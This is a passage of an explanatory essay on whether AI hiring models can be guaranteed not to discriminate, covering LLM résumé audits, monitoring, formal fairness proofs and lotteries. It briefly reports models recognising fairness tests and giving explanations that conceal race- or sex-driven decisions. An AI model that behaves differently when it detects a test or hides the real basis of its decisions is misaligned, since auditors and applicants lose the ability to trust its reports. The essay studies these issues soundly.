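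The effect of any one change was hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write out some reasoning before they answered, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 with particular instructions.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps were about as large without the language about diversity in Meta's description, which Karvonen and Marks had suspected was the cause. Even on résumés without names, the open models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory.

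Some of the change may come from how many candidates passed. Karvonen and Marks report the average acceptance rates of the four open models:

| Model | Simple prompt | Realistic prompt | Realistic prompt, after editing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.9% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 92.8% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 85.6% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

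If a model accepts 95 per cent of candidates, the acceptance rates of two equally large groups cannot differ by more than about 10 points, and a test shows little about how the model treats borderline cases. A gap of 2 points around Mistral Small's 86.9 per cent gives an impact ratio of about 0.98. A gap of 11 points around 39.7 per cent gives about 0.76, which is below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. But acceptance rates cannot explain every gap, since Gemma-3 27B developed one with the realistic prompt while still accepting 83 per cent of candidates.

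The last column of the table comes from a different remedy, which changes the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. While a language model reads a text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and used the difference to find a direction **u** that carries information about race. For each new list **v**, they then calculated

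**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit places every applicant halfway between the groups in that direction. They did the same for sex. The gaps then fell below 2.5 points in every setting they tried, and usually below 1, even when a college was the only clue to race.

The edit worked much better than the instructions, but it had side effects. Gemma-3 12B accepted 67 per cent of candidates, up from 53.5 per cent, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points. To make the edit, an employer needs access to the model's internal numbers, which vendors of commercial models do not normally provide. The evidence that the edit works still comes from tests with particular prompts.

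The experiments were also limited to résumés from one field and prompts without detailed job descriptions. The error bars treat the results for the four instructions as independent, although those results come from the same résumés, so the real uncertainty may be up to twice what the error bars show. A gap of 11 points would probably still be distinguishable from zero, but some of the smaller gaps might not be.

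### Why the audits disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. In the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues suggest that the gaps in favour of women and non-White candidates come from post-training, a later stage that developers use partly to correct bias. This would fit the change Gao and colleagues found between older and newer models, although they tested only one model from 2023. It would also fit the results of Wilson and Caliskan, who tested embedding models with extra training in tasks such as finding relevant documents.

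Audits of models with the same name can produce conflicting results. Gao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a yes or no about short invented profiles and found that it favoured White and male names. Gaebler and colleagues asked it to rate full teaching applications and found that it gave higher ratings to women and minority candidates. The two teams may also have used different versions of the model.

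A test's result can also depend on which names it uses. In their main tests, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the US population. When they chose equally common names, the result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9 per cent of tests and White names in 22.2 per cent. Both choices are valid, because equally common names help to separate race from familiarity, while White applicants in the United States do tend to have names that appear more often.

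A test's result can also change with the signal used for race or sex. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes Tonneau and colleagues' study of 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and even the direction of measured bias depended on how the prompt signalled the group. The result also depends on which résumés are compared. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with copies that had no name. On one résumé, one model rated the versions with Black, Hispanic and White names all lower than the version with no name. An auditor who compared only the named versions with each other would miss that penalty.

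The wording of a job advertisement can also reverse the gap between women's and men's scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small open models to rate how well jobs suited candidates, from 1 to 10. When advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", women scored 6.72 on average and men 6.85. When they used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", women scored 7.53 and men 7.11.

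Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for a recruitment company, also report that phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" penalise non-White candidates. Black candidates did lose more points than White ones when such phrases replaced inclusive language, but they started 1.29 points ahead and were still 0.09 ahead afterwards. The prompts also stated each candidate's race or sex outright, which real applications often do not.

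Whether a model rates applicants one at a time or ranks them side by side seems to matter less than some researchers thought. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them but penalised some of them when ranking them. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring and did not find it. They did find that being listed first raised an applicant's rank by about a tenth of a place, which was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured in the rankings.

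Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models could often recognise a test. Some ranking tests used the same profile under four names. When later asked the purpose of such a request, the models answered that it was a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. They ranked the four applicants equal in every case, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may just reflect how similar the applications were. When Vohra and Ravikiran mixed profiles of different quality, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2 per cent of the time. Employers rarely receive four copies of one résumé, so equal rankings of near-identical profiles give little information about how a model ranks real applicants.

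The audits could therefore all be correct about what they tested. An employer who wants to know whether its own screening discriminates has to test the model with its own prompt, job advertisements and applicants, and the result may no longer hold when one of these changes.

### A different pool of applicants

The softball model, which rejects everyone who mentions the sport, had an impact ratio of 0.84 when 20 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men mentioned it. If the employer then advertises through a women's sports league and 40 per cent of the women who apply mention softball, the ratio falls to 60 ÷ 95, or 0.63. The model still gives every résumé the same score as before. Even a rise to 25 per cent would bring the ratio below four-fifths.

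The bound from a clean series of paired tests can stop holding in the same way. The model described earlier failed the pronoun test for 2 applicants in 10,000, all of whom had career breaks. If the employer starts a programme for people returning to work, and the share of applicants with a career break rises from 2 to 20 per cent, the failure rate rises to 20 in 10,000, far above the bound that 10,000 clean tests gave.

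Populations also change without any decision by the employer. The census data that Besse and colleagues used, which researchers call Adult, describe Americans in 1994. *Retiring Adult* (2021) offers new datasets to replace them. A model that treated men and women equally on the old data would have been tested on a workforce whose jobs, pay and education differed from today's.

### A different pass mark

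An employer with more applicants than interview slots may raise the pass mark. Suppose a model gives 1,000 men and 1,000 women these scores:

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 140 |
| 4 | 300 | 380 |
| 3 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 | 50 | 30 |

Men and women have the same average score, 3.45, so an audit that compared only average scores would find no difference. If the pass mark is 4, then 500 men and 520 women pass, and the impact ratio is 0.96. If the employer can interview only 340 people and raises the pass mark to 5, then 200 men and 140 women pass, and the ratio is 0.70. The same scores therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule at a pass mark of 4 but fail it at 5.

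The scores in this example have an unusual shape, but bell curves can produce a similar effect when the averages differ slightly. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The impact ratio is 0.94 if the pass mark is set so that 84 per cent of men pass, 0.84 if half of men pass, and 0.73 if 16 per cent of men pass. An employer that tests a model on an easy first screening and later uses it to fill a few competitive jobs may therefore find a much larger disparity than the test showed.

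Gaebler and colleagues saw some signs of this with real applicants. They converted GPT-3.5's ratings into pass-or-fail decisions using three pass marks. At a pass mark of 3, the groups passed at nearly the same rates. At 4, White applicants passed more often than Black and Hispanic applicants, and at 5, less often. The estimates were imprecise, so the reversal could be partly due to chance.

### Another decision after the score

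Most hiring models do not make the final decision alone. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that algorithms that are each fair in isolation can form an unfair system when combined.

Suppose an employer assesses résumés with one model and recorded interviews with another, and invites only applicants who pass both. Out of 100 men and 100 women, each model passes 50 of each, so each has an impact ratio of 1.0. But the same 50 men pass both models, while only 25 women do. The employer therefore invites 50 men and 25 women, a ratio of 0.5. Two auditors who each examined one model would correctly report equal selection rates.

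Smaller disparities can also build up. If a model passes women at 85 per cent of men's rate, and a recruiter then picks from the remaining applicants with the same disparity, the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which fails the four-fifths rule even though each stage satisfies it. Dwork and Ilvento found that careful combinations of seemingly unfair parts can also be fair. A recruiter who notices that a model underrates women might correct for it.

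There is some evidence that people often follow a model's recommendations instead of correcting them. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI system that had racial preferences. Even when the system was moderately biased, participants followed its recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time. An employer who tested the model alone, expecting recruiters to catch its mistakes, may have relied on them too much.

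### A new version of the model

An employer that uses a language model through a vendor may get a new version without asking for one, and its bias can differ from the old version's. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap. If an employer had tested GPT-3.5-turbo and corrected for its preference, the same correction would have made GPT-4o-mini's disparity worse.

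These were separate products with different names, so an employer could have known when it switched. The audit does not show how often vendors change a model's behaviour under the same name, but it suggests that switching models to save money could affect bias as much as an update. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B had no significant racial gap but favoured women.

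A new version can be better than the old one, as GPT-5.4-mini seems to be on this measure, but the employer needs new tests to find out. It can also ask the vendor to keep the old version running, so that the test result still applies until the vendor withdraws that version.

### Whether monitoring can catch the change

An employer can keep testing a model while using it. It can record who passes, calculate the impact ratio every month, and repeat the paired tests whenever it changes the model or the prompt. This would catch many of the changes described above. If the softball model's impact ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.63, data from about 100 applicants would often be enough to reveal the drop. Paired tests on a new version can take less than an hour, so the employer can run them before using that version on any applicant.

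An employer can repeat a test after each relevant change only if someone knows the change has happened. Karvonen and Marks produced gaps between groups by adding a description of the company's culture to the prompt. If an employer's prompt includes text from its careers page, someone in marketing could rewrite that page without knowing that this also changes the hiring model's input.

Reading the model's explanations may not help either. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasons models gave in settings where their decisions were biased, and found none that mentioned race or sex. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, calling the skills from her government work transferable. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly because his experience was mainly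 in government and the military. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to question it.

Selection rates don't depend on explanations, but small changes in them take time to detect. Twelve monthly checks at the usual 5 per cent significance level would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if nothing had changed, and a stricter threshold delays the detection of real changes. The delay is longest for small groups. If a group's selection rate falls to 16 per cent while everyone else's stays at 20 per cent, an auditor needs between 500 and 600 members of the group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the group makes up 1 per cent of 10,000 applications a year, collecting that many applications takes five or six years.

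The wait is shorter for larger groups, but applicants still miss out on jobs in the meantime. Suppose an employer gets applications from 100 men and 100 women a month, and an update reduces women's selection rate from 20 to 16 per cent. To have the same 80 per cent chance of noticing the drop, the employer needs the 1,150 applicants of each sex calculated earlier, which takes nearly a year. By then the model has rejected about 966 women, about 46 of whom would have passed at the old rate, and the employer has probably filled the jobs.

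## What a mathematical proof can show

Monitoring reveals a disparity only after the model has rejected people. A mathematical proof could rule out the disparity before anyone applies, but only if someone has first defined "fair" as a mathematical statement about the model.

*FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) builds the statement to be proved from a decision program, a population model and a formula. The program takes an applicant's details and decides whether to hire. The population model is an assumed probability distribution of applicants and their characteristics. The formula relates the probabilities of different decisions, for example by requiring an impact ratio of at least 0.8. A proof shows that the formula is true if applicants are distributed as the population model assumes and the program makes the decisions.

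### A proof by hand

Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, give an example small enough to work out on paper. A program offers a job to anyone who went to one of the top five colleges or has more than five years' experience:

offer a job if college rank ≤ 5 or experience > 5

In the population model, college rank follows a bell curve with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, for men and women alike. Experience follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 years, but its mean is 15 years for men and 10 for women.

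The program rejects only people who fail both conditions. About 97.7 per cent of applicants went to a college outside the top five. About 2.3 per cent of men and 15.9 per cent of women have five years' experience or less. College rank and experience are unrelated within each sex in this model, so the share who fail both conditions is the product of the two:

men rejected = 0.977 × 0.023 = 0.022

women rejected = 0.977 × 0.159 = 0.155

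The program therefore offers jobs to 97.8 per cent of men and 84.5 per cent of women. The ratio is 0.86, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. This ratio has no sampling error because it was calculated without running the program on any applicants.

If women average 8 years' experience instead of 10, about 27.4 per cent of them have five years or less. The program then offers jobs to 73.2 per cent of women, and the ratio falls to 0.75. The program now fails the four-fifths rule, although it is unchanged and never reads an applicant's sex. It fails whenever women's mean experience is below about 8.8 years.

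### Exact proofs with FairSquare

The job-offer program is easy to analyse because it tests college rank and experience separately, whereas Albarghouthi and colleagues' own example combines them. Their program hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose years of experience minus college rank is more than −5. It does not use ethnicity, but in the population model, members of a protected minority attend colleges ranked five places lower on average. The formula requires the minority's hiring rate to be more than 90 per cent of the majority's.

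On a graph of college rank against experience, the people this program hires fill a region with a sloping edge. A tool called FairSquare finds the probability of being in such a region by filling it with rectangles, because the probability of being in a rectangle is a simple product. For example, the program hires every majority applicant whose college ranks between 5 and 15 and who has more than 10 years' experience, which is 6.8 per cent of the majority. It also hires all those from top-five colleges, who are another 2.3 per cent, so it hires at least 9.1 per cent of the majority.

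Rectangles of rejected applicants give an upper limit on the share hired. The program rejects everyone with a college rank above 15 and at most 10 years' experience, and everyone with a rank above 25 and between 10 and 20 years' experience. These applicants make up 65.9 per cent of the majority, so the program hires at most 34.1 per cent of the majority. FairSquare keeps finding rectangles with a solver, software that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, until the limits are close enough to show whether the ratio is above 0.9. It therefore doesn't need the exact probabilities.

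A direct calculation shows that the program hires about 18.6 per cent of the majority and 9.0 per cent of the minority, a ratio of 0.48. FairSquare proved this program unfair by the chosen formula. Albarghouthi and colleagues then changed the program to multiply experience by five before subtracting college rank. This raised the ratio to about 0.95, and FairSquare proved the new version fair.

The second proof is correct, but the change also raised the majority's hiring rate to about 87 per cent, and most employers cannot hire nearly everyone. If the employer keeps the new weighting but raises the cut-off until it hires 18.6 per cent of the majority again, the ratio is about 0.72. Roughly half of the improvement came from hiring more people. The formula includes only the ratio, so the proof does not account for how many people are hired.

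FairSquare's main weakness is that it can handle only small programs. Bastani and colleagues ran it on 39 problems, each of which paired a small classifier with a population model. The classifiers included decision trees with up to 44 nodes and neural networks with at most two hidden neurons, the units between a network's inputs and its output. The largest neural network problem had 37 parameters, counting those in the population model. FairSquare settled 35 of the 39 within 15 minutes each. With one simple population model, it took 6 seconds for a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, and 436 seconds when the network had three inputs.

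### Sampling from the population model

Bastani and colleagues avoid the geometry by simulating applicants. Their tool, VeriFair, draws imaginary people from the population model, runs the program on them and counts the offers. It doesn't need access to the program's inner workings. It keeps drawing people until the estimated ratio is far enough from the threshold to give an answer with a chosen probability of error.

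A tool that checks its results after every draw has many chances to stop on a misleading one, just as monthly audits have many chances to raise a false alarm. VeriFair therefore uses a margin of error that remains valid however often it checks. After *n* draws from a group, the estimated selection rate is within

ε = √{[0.6 × ln(log₁.₁ *n* + 1) + (5/9) × ln(24/δ)] ÷ *n*}

of the true rate, except with probability δ. If the whole answer may be wrong with probability Δ, each of the two groups gets half of this, so δ = Δ/2.

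For the job-offer program and a Δ of one in 10 billion, the formula gives roughly these numbers of draws:

| Women's mean experience | Women offered jobs | Ratio | Draws needed per sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 84.5% | 0.86 | 17,000 |
| 9 years | 79.3% | 0.81 | 510,000 |
| 8.8 years | 78.2% | 0.80 | no limit |
| 8 years | 73.2% | 0.75 | 23,000 |

An auditor who needs data on half a million real women may wait years for it, but simulating that many takes only computing time. If the ratio is exactly at the threshold, though, no number of simulated women will be enough to determine whether the model meets it. FairSquare can't determine this either, because its upper and lower limits on the ratio would never both fall on the same side of the threshold.

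VeriFair does not verify a program under the narrow definition of verification, because it tests a sample and can be wrong. Bastani and colleagues reply that an error probability of one in 10 billion is too small to matter in practice, which is reasonable for sampling error. VeriFair finished all 39 problems, each in less than 200 seconds, and agreed with FairSquare on the 35 that FairSquare had settled. But the one in 10 billion covers only the risk of an unlucky sample, not the risk that the population model is wrong, which is surely much larger.

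VeriFair can handle much larger models. Bastani and colleagues applied it to a neural network that decides whether a sketch shows a dog. They checked whether the network recognised dogs drawn by people outside the United States at least 85 per cent as often as dogs drawn by Americans. The population model consisted of neural networks trained to produce sketches like those of each group. Together, the classifier and the population model had about 16 million parameters.

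VeriFair needed 14,000 sketches to reach an answer with an error probability of one in 100,000, and 28,000 sketches, or about ten minutes, for one in 10 billion. Doubling the sketches was enough because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the error probability. VeriFair found the classifier unfair because its true ratio, about 0.59, was below the required ratio. When Bastani and colleagues set the required ratio to 0.59, VeriFair had not reached an answer after 96 hours, so they stopped the run. With the required ratio at 0.60, it reached an answer in 84 hours.

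VeriFair would have taken about as long to return a verdict of fair if the ratio had been as far above the threshold as it was below, so the network's size does not prevent such a verdict. However, the verdict would apply to sketches from the population model, which is itself a neural network fitted to data. If that model imitates foreigners' drawings of dogs badly, VeriFair's very high confidence will apply to sketches unlike the ones foreigners actually draw.

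### Searching for two applicants who differ only in sex

Most proofs of individual fairness in neural networks use a narrow definition, which requires that two applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic get the same result. Checking this corresponds to running a paired test on every possible applicant. It doesn't require a model of the applicant population, because a single counterexample violates the definition, however rare such applicants would be.

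A solver can look for a counterexample by comparing two copies of the network. It gives both copies the same qualifications but a different sex to each, and searches for qualifications that make their outputs differ. If it proves that none exist, the network is fair in this sense.

A network with one neuron is enough to show how the search covers infinitely many applicants. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and, in the usual design, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the neuron calculates

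*h* = max(0, experience − 2 − *w*)

where *w* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and an applicant passes if *h* is at least 3. The solver considers three cases. With two years' experience or less, *h* is zero for both sexes and both fail. Between two and three years, only the man's *h* is positive, but it is at most 1, so both still fail. Above three years, the man's *h* is always one more than the woman's, and with between five and six years he passes and she fails. The solver might return 5.5 years as its counterexample.

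If the employer had limited the solver to applicants with up to four years' experience, the solver would have proved the same network fair, because a proof of this kind covers only a stated range of inputs.

One neuron in each copy gave three cases. With 24 neurons in each copy, there are up to 2^48 (about 281 trillion) combinations of active and inactive neurons. Solvers can often rule out many combinations at once, but the work can still grow very quickly as neurons are added.

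*Fairify* (Biswas, 2022) makes the search easier by dividing the possible applicants into parts. Within each part, many neurons always output zero, so the tool can remove them before it calls the solver. For each part, it tries to return a proof or a counterexample. Biswas ran Fairify on 25 real-world networks. According to *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025), it found counterexamples in 19, left six undecided and proved none fair. On one network that predicts income, Fairify spent almost three hours on 21 of the 16,000 parts, finding counterexamples in 15 and leaving six undecided.

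These results are weak evidence of how much the networks discriminate, because a network that treats men and women alike across a million realistic applicants still fails if one strange combination of inputs produces a different answer for a man and a woman. The results do suggest that ordinary training seldom produces a network that passes, at least when the protected characteristic is one of the inputs.

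Different solvers can also disagree. Akash and colleagues compared their program HyFair with Fairify on 20 networks of 10 to 318 neurons. HyFair found more counterexamples than Fairify in 17 of them, including five in which Fairify had found none, so Fairify's failure to find one was not evidence of fairness. HyFair found no counterexamples in two other networks, which Akash and colleagues describe as certified, but their results show that Fairify found counterexamples in both. If the two tools were checking the same property over the same inputs, a valid counterexample would refute the certificate. An employer who relies on a computer-generated proof therefore also relies on the software that produced it, and should ask whether the solver completed its proof or just stopped searching.

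### Measuring how unfair a network is

If a proof only gives a yes-or-no answer, a model with one strange counterexample gets the same result as a model that discriminates widely. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) works out which inputs a network accepts for each group and measures how much the results differ. One measure counts the people whose result would change if only their race changed. A second compares the sizes of the regions of inputs accepted for each group, so it needs no population model. A third assigns everyone the same race and compares how often the network accepts each group's typical characteristics, so it can detect proxies for race, which the first two do not measure.

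The networks were small, with three or four hidden layers of eight neurons each. One set, trained on records of criminal defendants, predicted whether a person's risk score was high. The first measure averaged 0.155 across four of the smaller networks. Randomly shuffling race in the training data reduced that average to 0.029, but the third measure fell only from 0.38 to 0.22. The networks had mostly stopped using race directly but still relied on characteristics that differed between Black and white defendants.

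Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues got better results with another method. They looked for training records whose result changed when they changed the person's race, and added copies of those records with the other race and the same label. This reduced the first measure to 0.023 and the third to 0.09, with little loss of accuracy. An engineer who looked only at the first measure would have found the two methods about equally good.

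The method does not extend easily to models with many inputs. To handle probabilities, it divides the range of each continuous input into intervals, which makes the probabilities approximate. If each range is divided into ten intervals, 11 continuous inputs have 10^11 combinations, as do 11 categorical inputs with ten options each. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues describe a set of health records with 11 inputs of each kind, but they report results only for two data sets with fewer inputs.

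### Networks trained to be fair from the start

Zhang and Sun try to avoid the search. They start with a network that is easy to prove fair and train it in a way meant to keep it fair. If all the weights are zero, for instance, the network gives everyone the same answer and cannot treat men and women differently. Such a network does not learn properly, so they use very small random weights and check the result with Fairify. Fairify proved all six starting networks fair over the full range of inputs, taking between 2 and 38 minutes for each. These networks had five hidden layers, with 124 neurons in all.

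During training, the procedure sometimes replaces the protected characteristic in an example with a random alternative. If there are two possible values, it keeps the true one with probability

e^γ ÷ (e^γ + 1)

When γ is zero, this is a coin toss, so the value the network receives carries no information about the person. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that the changes to the relevant weights should cancel out on average, leaving the network no more sensitive to the characteristic than before.

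Zhang and Sun used the new method to train networks on six data sets, and tried nine combinations of data set and protected characteristic. On test data, changing the characteristic never changed a result. With ordinary training on law students' records, only 25.6 per cent of people kept the same result when their sex was changed. The new method was almost as accurate as ordinary training on those records, at 84.40 per cent compared with 84.41, but on criminal defendants' records accuracy fell from 72.5 to 67.8 per cent. The largest network they trained had about 8.4 million parameters, far more than exact solvers have handled in the work described here.

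Zhang and Sun say that their method guarantees individual fairness, but the supporting theorem shows only that a network is *expected* to remain fair after an update, and it relies on random variation becoming negligible. Fairness on average does not guarantee fairness to every applicant. Suppose training gives sex a weight of +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average weight is zero, but every trained network treats men and women differently. Zhang and Sun also put an upper limit on the probability of a large deviation. More training examples lower that limit but do not reduce it to zero.

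They also used Fairify only on the starting networks. They checked the trained networks with paired tests on the people in the test data, which is strong evidence for similar people but not a proof for every input.

An employer can often get an exact guarantee of the same property much more easily by leaving sex out of the inputs. The softball model does this, but it still penalises women. Solvers are most useful when there is a legitimate reason for a model to take a protected characteristic as an input, or when an auditor has to check a model that already does.

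### Certifying a language model's output

Hiding an applicant's sex from a language model is harder, because the model reads the whole résumé and can pick up names, pronouns and many other clues. Language models are also far larger than the networks that exact solvers have handled. *COFT* (2026) therefore aims for a statistical guarantee about each step of the model's writing.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every possible next token. COFT runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy that hides the protected characteristic. It combines the two sets of scores to reduce the differences between them, then keeps only tokens that pass a statistical filter for both prompts. The developer does not have to retrain the model.

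The filter uses a method called conformal prediction. In a simple version, a developer collects 99 calibration examples and gives each an error score. If a new case is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, it has at most a 5 per cent chance of having one of the five highest scores, ignoring ties. The developer can therefore set a limit that new cases' scores will stay within at least 95 per cent of the time, without knowing how the scores are distributed.

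*COFT* certifies, with a stated probability, that the choice of the next token is stable when the protected characteristic is hidden. This does not certify a hiring decision. A 200-token explanation requires 200 such choices, and if each had an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, at least one would fail 87 per cent of the time. Most of those failures might be harmless, but one could change the recommendation.

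The guarantee is also an average over cases. If disabled people write 1 per cent of the applications, a 99 per cent guarantee could hold even if the method failed for every one of them. If the copy hides "she" but leaves in a proxy such as softball, the model can reject the applicant in both versions. The paper warns users not to mistake its guarantees for total immunity from bias, particularly when the data in use differ from the calibration data. In its experiments, the method reduced measured bias on standard tests while largely preserving performance, so it may well be useful even where the guarantee shows little about hiring.

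### What the proofs depend on

A proof's relevance depends on the formula it proves. When women's mean experience is 10 years, the job-offer program's ratio of 0.86 satisfies the four-fifths rule and the 0.85 that Bastani and colleagues required in their experiments, but not the 0.9 in Albarghouthi and colleagues' example. When the mean is 8 years, the program fails all three. It still satisfies individual fairness in the narrow sense, because it never reads the applicant's sex. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a proof of the program's fairness even though an enforcement agency would treat its selection rates as evidence of adverse impact.

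Proofs about selection rates also depend on the population model. The 39 problems that FairSquare and VeriFair were run on consisted of 13 classifiers, each paired with three population models. With the model that treated all characteristics as independent, VeriFair found all 13 classifiers fair. With either of the other two models, which allowed characteristics to depend on one another, it found seven unfair. If either of those models was right, an employer who assumed independence for convenience would have accepted seven unfair classifiers as fair.

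Getting the averages right may not be enough. Suppose a quarter of women have about 1.3 years' experience and the rest have about 12.9. Their mean is still 10 years and the standard deviation is still 5, but the job-offer program now rejects nearly all of the first group, and the ratio falls from 0.86 to 0.77. The original bell curve is unrealistic too, since it gives about 2 per cent of women less than zero years' experience.

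As Bastani and colleagues say, engineers can easily fit a population model to data, but the model can be no better than the data, which may contain few members of small groups and describe last year's applicants. They also suggest running VeriFair on real people as they arrive. This removes the need for a population model, but an unfair program could remain in use until enough applicants had arrived for VeriFair to detect the problem.

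Proofs of individual fairness don't need a population model, but someone has to decide which people count as similar. The proofs described here compare only people who are identical except for a protected characteristic. With a broader measure of similarity, someone would have to decide whether a career break counts as a difference, and the solver would have more pairs to search.

Finally, a proof applies only to the system it defines. The job-offer program takes years of experience as a number, which another program or a person must calculate from the résumé. Suppose a résumé reader counts only an applicant's longest unbroken period of work. A woman who worked four years, took a break to look after a child and then worked another four would be credited with four years' experience instead of eight, and the job-offer program would reject her unless she went to a top-five college. The proof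 about the job-offer program would still be correct. To catch the error, an engineer would have to include the résumé reader in the proof and specify how it should count experience.

These dependencies can be useful if the employer writes them down. Under the original assumptions, the job-offer program satisfies the four-fifths rule as long as women's mean experience stays above about 8.8 years. An employer can check the mean in each month's applications before the program makes any decisions, and stop using the program if the mean falls too low.

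## In what sense the guarantee is impossible

The argument that a hiring model cannot be guaranteed never to discriminate has five premises. A guarantee needs a complete specification, but people have not agreed on one for non-discrimination. Tests cover only a sample of cases, and proofs cover only what someone has formalised. The applicants and the hiring process also keep changing. Each premise is open to a decent objection, and with those objections taken into account, the argument supports a narrower conclusion than the word "impossible" suggests.

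### Objections to the premises

A guarantee does not always need a complete specification. A customs officer can guarantee that an empty box contains no contraband without knowing everything that counts as contraband. Similarly, an employer would not have to define discrimination if its model had some simpler property that ruled out discrimination under every definition. A lottery is the obvious candidate for a procedure with this property.

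A legislature can also choose a definition that not everybody likes, so the lack of an agreed one need not be final. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, stresses how many choices this involves. In 2016, researchers removing bias from a program's representation of words deleted the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so they had to judge which links were harmful stereotypes. Großmann also discusses a proposal to let a fair process choose the principles, and points out that somebody would then have to define a fair process. But people obey laws passed by parliaments without agreeing on a theory of fair procedure.

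If a statute defined discrimination as an impact ratio below 0.8, a vendor could try to guarantee compliance with the statute. A rejected applicant could still say that the model had discriminated against her in the ordinary sense. Großmann makes the more useful point that people should fix the target in advance. If a vendor promises only "no discrimination", it has not fixed a target, and people can describe almost any bad outcome as a failure afterwards.

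The premise about tests is false for small programs, since 204 tests were enough to verify the hiring rule. It holds for a résumé model, where the bound from the rule of three never reaches zero, but even there the premise rules out only a guarantee that relies on tests alone.

Proofs in every field, including arithmetic, cover only what someone has formalised. This limit matters in hiring because people disagree about what to formalise. Where they agree, for instance that replacing "she" with "he" should not change a score, a proof can settle whether a model complies.

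Finally, some properties do not depend on who applies. If a model has no input for pronouns, changing an applicant's pronouns will not alter the score, now or next year. An employer can also keep the model, the prompt and the pass mark the same. But selection rates do depend on who applies. For example, the job-offer program's ratio fell when women's average experience fell.

An employer can therefore have a guarantee that a fixed system has a precisely defined property. If that property concerns selection rates, the guarantee must also assume a particular population of applicants. The premises still rule out an unconditional guarantee that a model never discriminates in any sense of the word, unless some procedure satisfies every definition of non-discrimination at once.

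### Choosing applicants by lottery

A lottery ignores all of the applicants' characteristics. In the earlier example, 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 300 of the 1,000 in group B were qualified, and the model passed 640 people, 480 of them qualified. A lottery that passes 640 of the 2,000 applicants at random gives each of them a 32 per cent chance of passing.

The groups then have equal expected selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. The lottery satisfies individual fairness, because any two applicants have the same chance of passing. It also satisfies counterfactual fairness, because nobody's chance would change if they had belonged to another group. But it fails equal precision. A random sample from each group reproduces that group's base rate, so about 50 per cent of the people who pass from group A are qualified, compared with about 30 per cent from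 group B.

No selection procedure can give two groups equal selection rates, true positive rates (TPR) and precision (PPV) if the share of qualified applicants, *p*, differs between them, unless no qualified applicant passes. This is because the selection rate equals *p* × TPR ÷ PPV. A lottery's precision therefore differs between the groups, but hardly anybody would call a lottery discriminatory for that reason. It is probably as close as a selection procedure can get to guaranteed non-discrimination.

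A lottery gives every applicant an equal chance, but the results of a particular draw can be quite unequal. If 500 men and 500 women enter a draw for 100 places, women's selection rate will be less than four-fifths of men's about one time in eight, and men's will be less than four-fifths of women's equally often. If ten of the 1,000 applicants belong to a small ethnic group, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of them gets a place. The employer could prevent this by holding a separate draw for each group, but it would then be using the characteristic that the lottery was supposed to ignore.

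The lottery also selects fewer qualified applicants. Only 256 of the 640 people it passes are likely to be qualified, compared with the model's 480, and a qualified applicant's chance of passing falls from 60 to 32 per cent. If the employer sent a random half of the applications to the model and the rest to the lottery, more qualified applicants would be likely to pass than under the lottery alone, but the expected selection rates would still differ, at 36 and 28 per cent. Compared with using the model alone, the impact ratio would rise from 0.6 to 0.78, and the share of successful applicants who were qualified would fall from 75 to 57.5 per cent.

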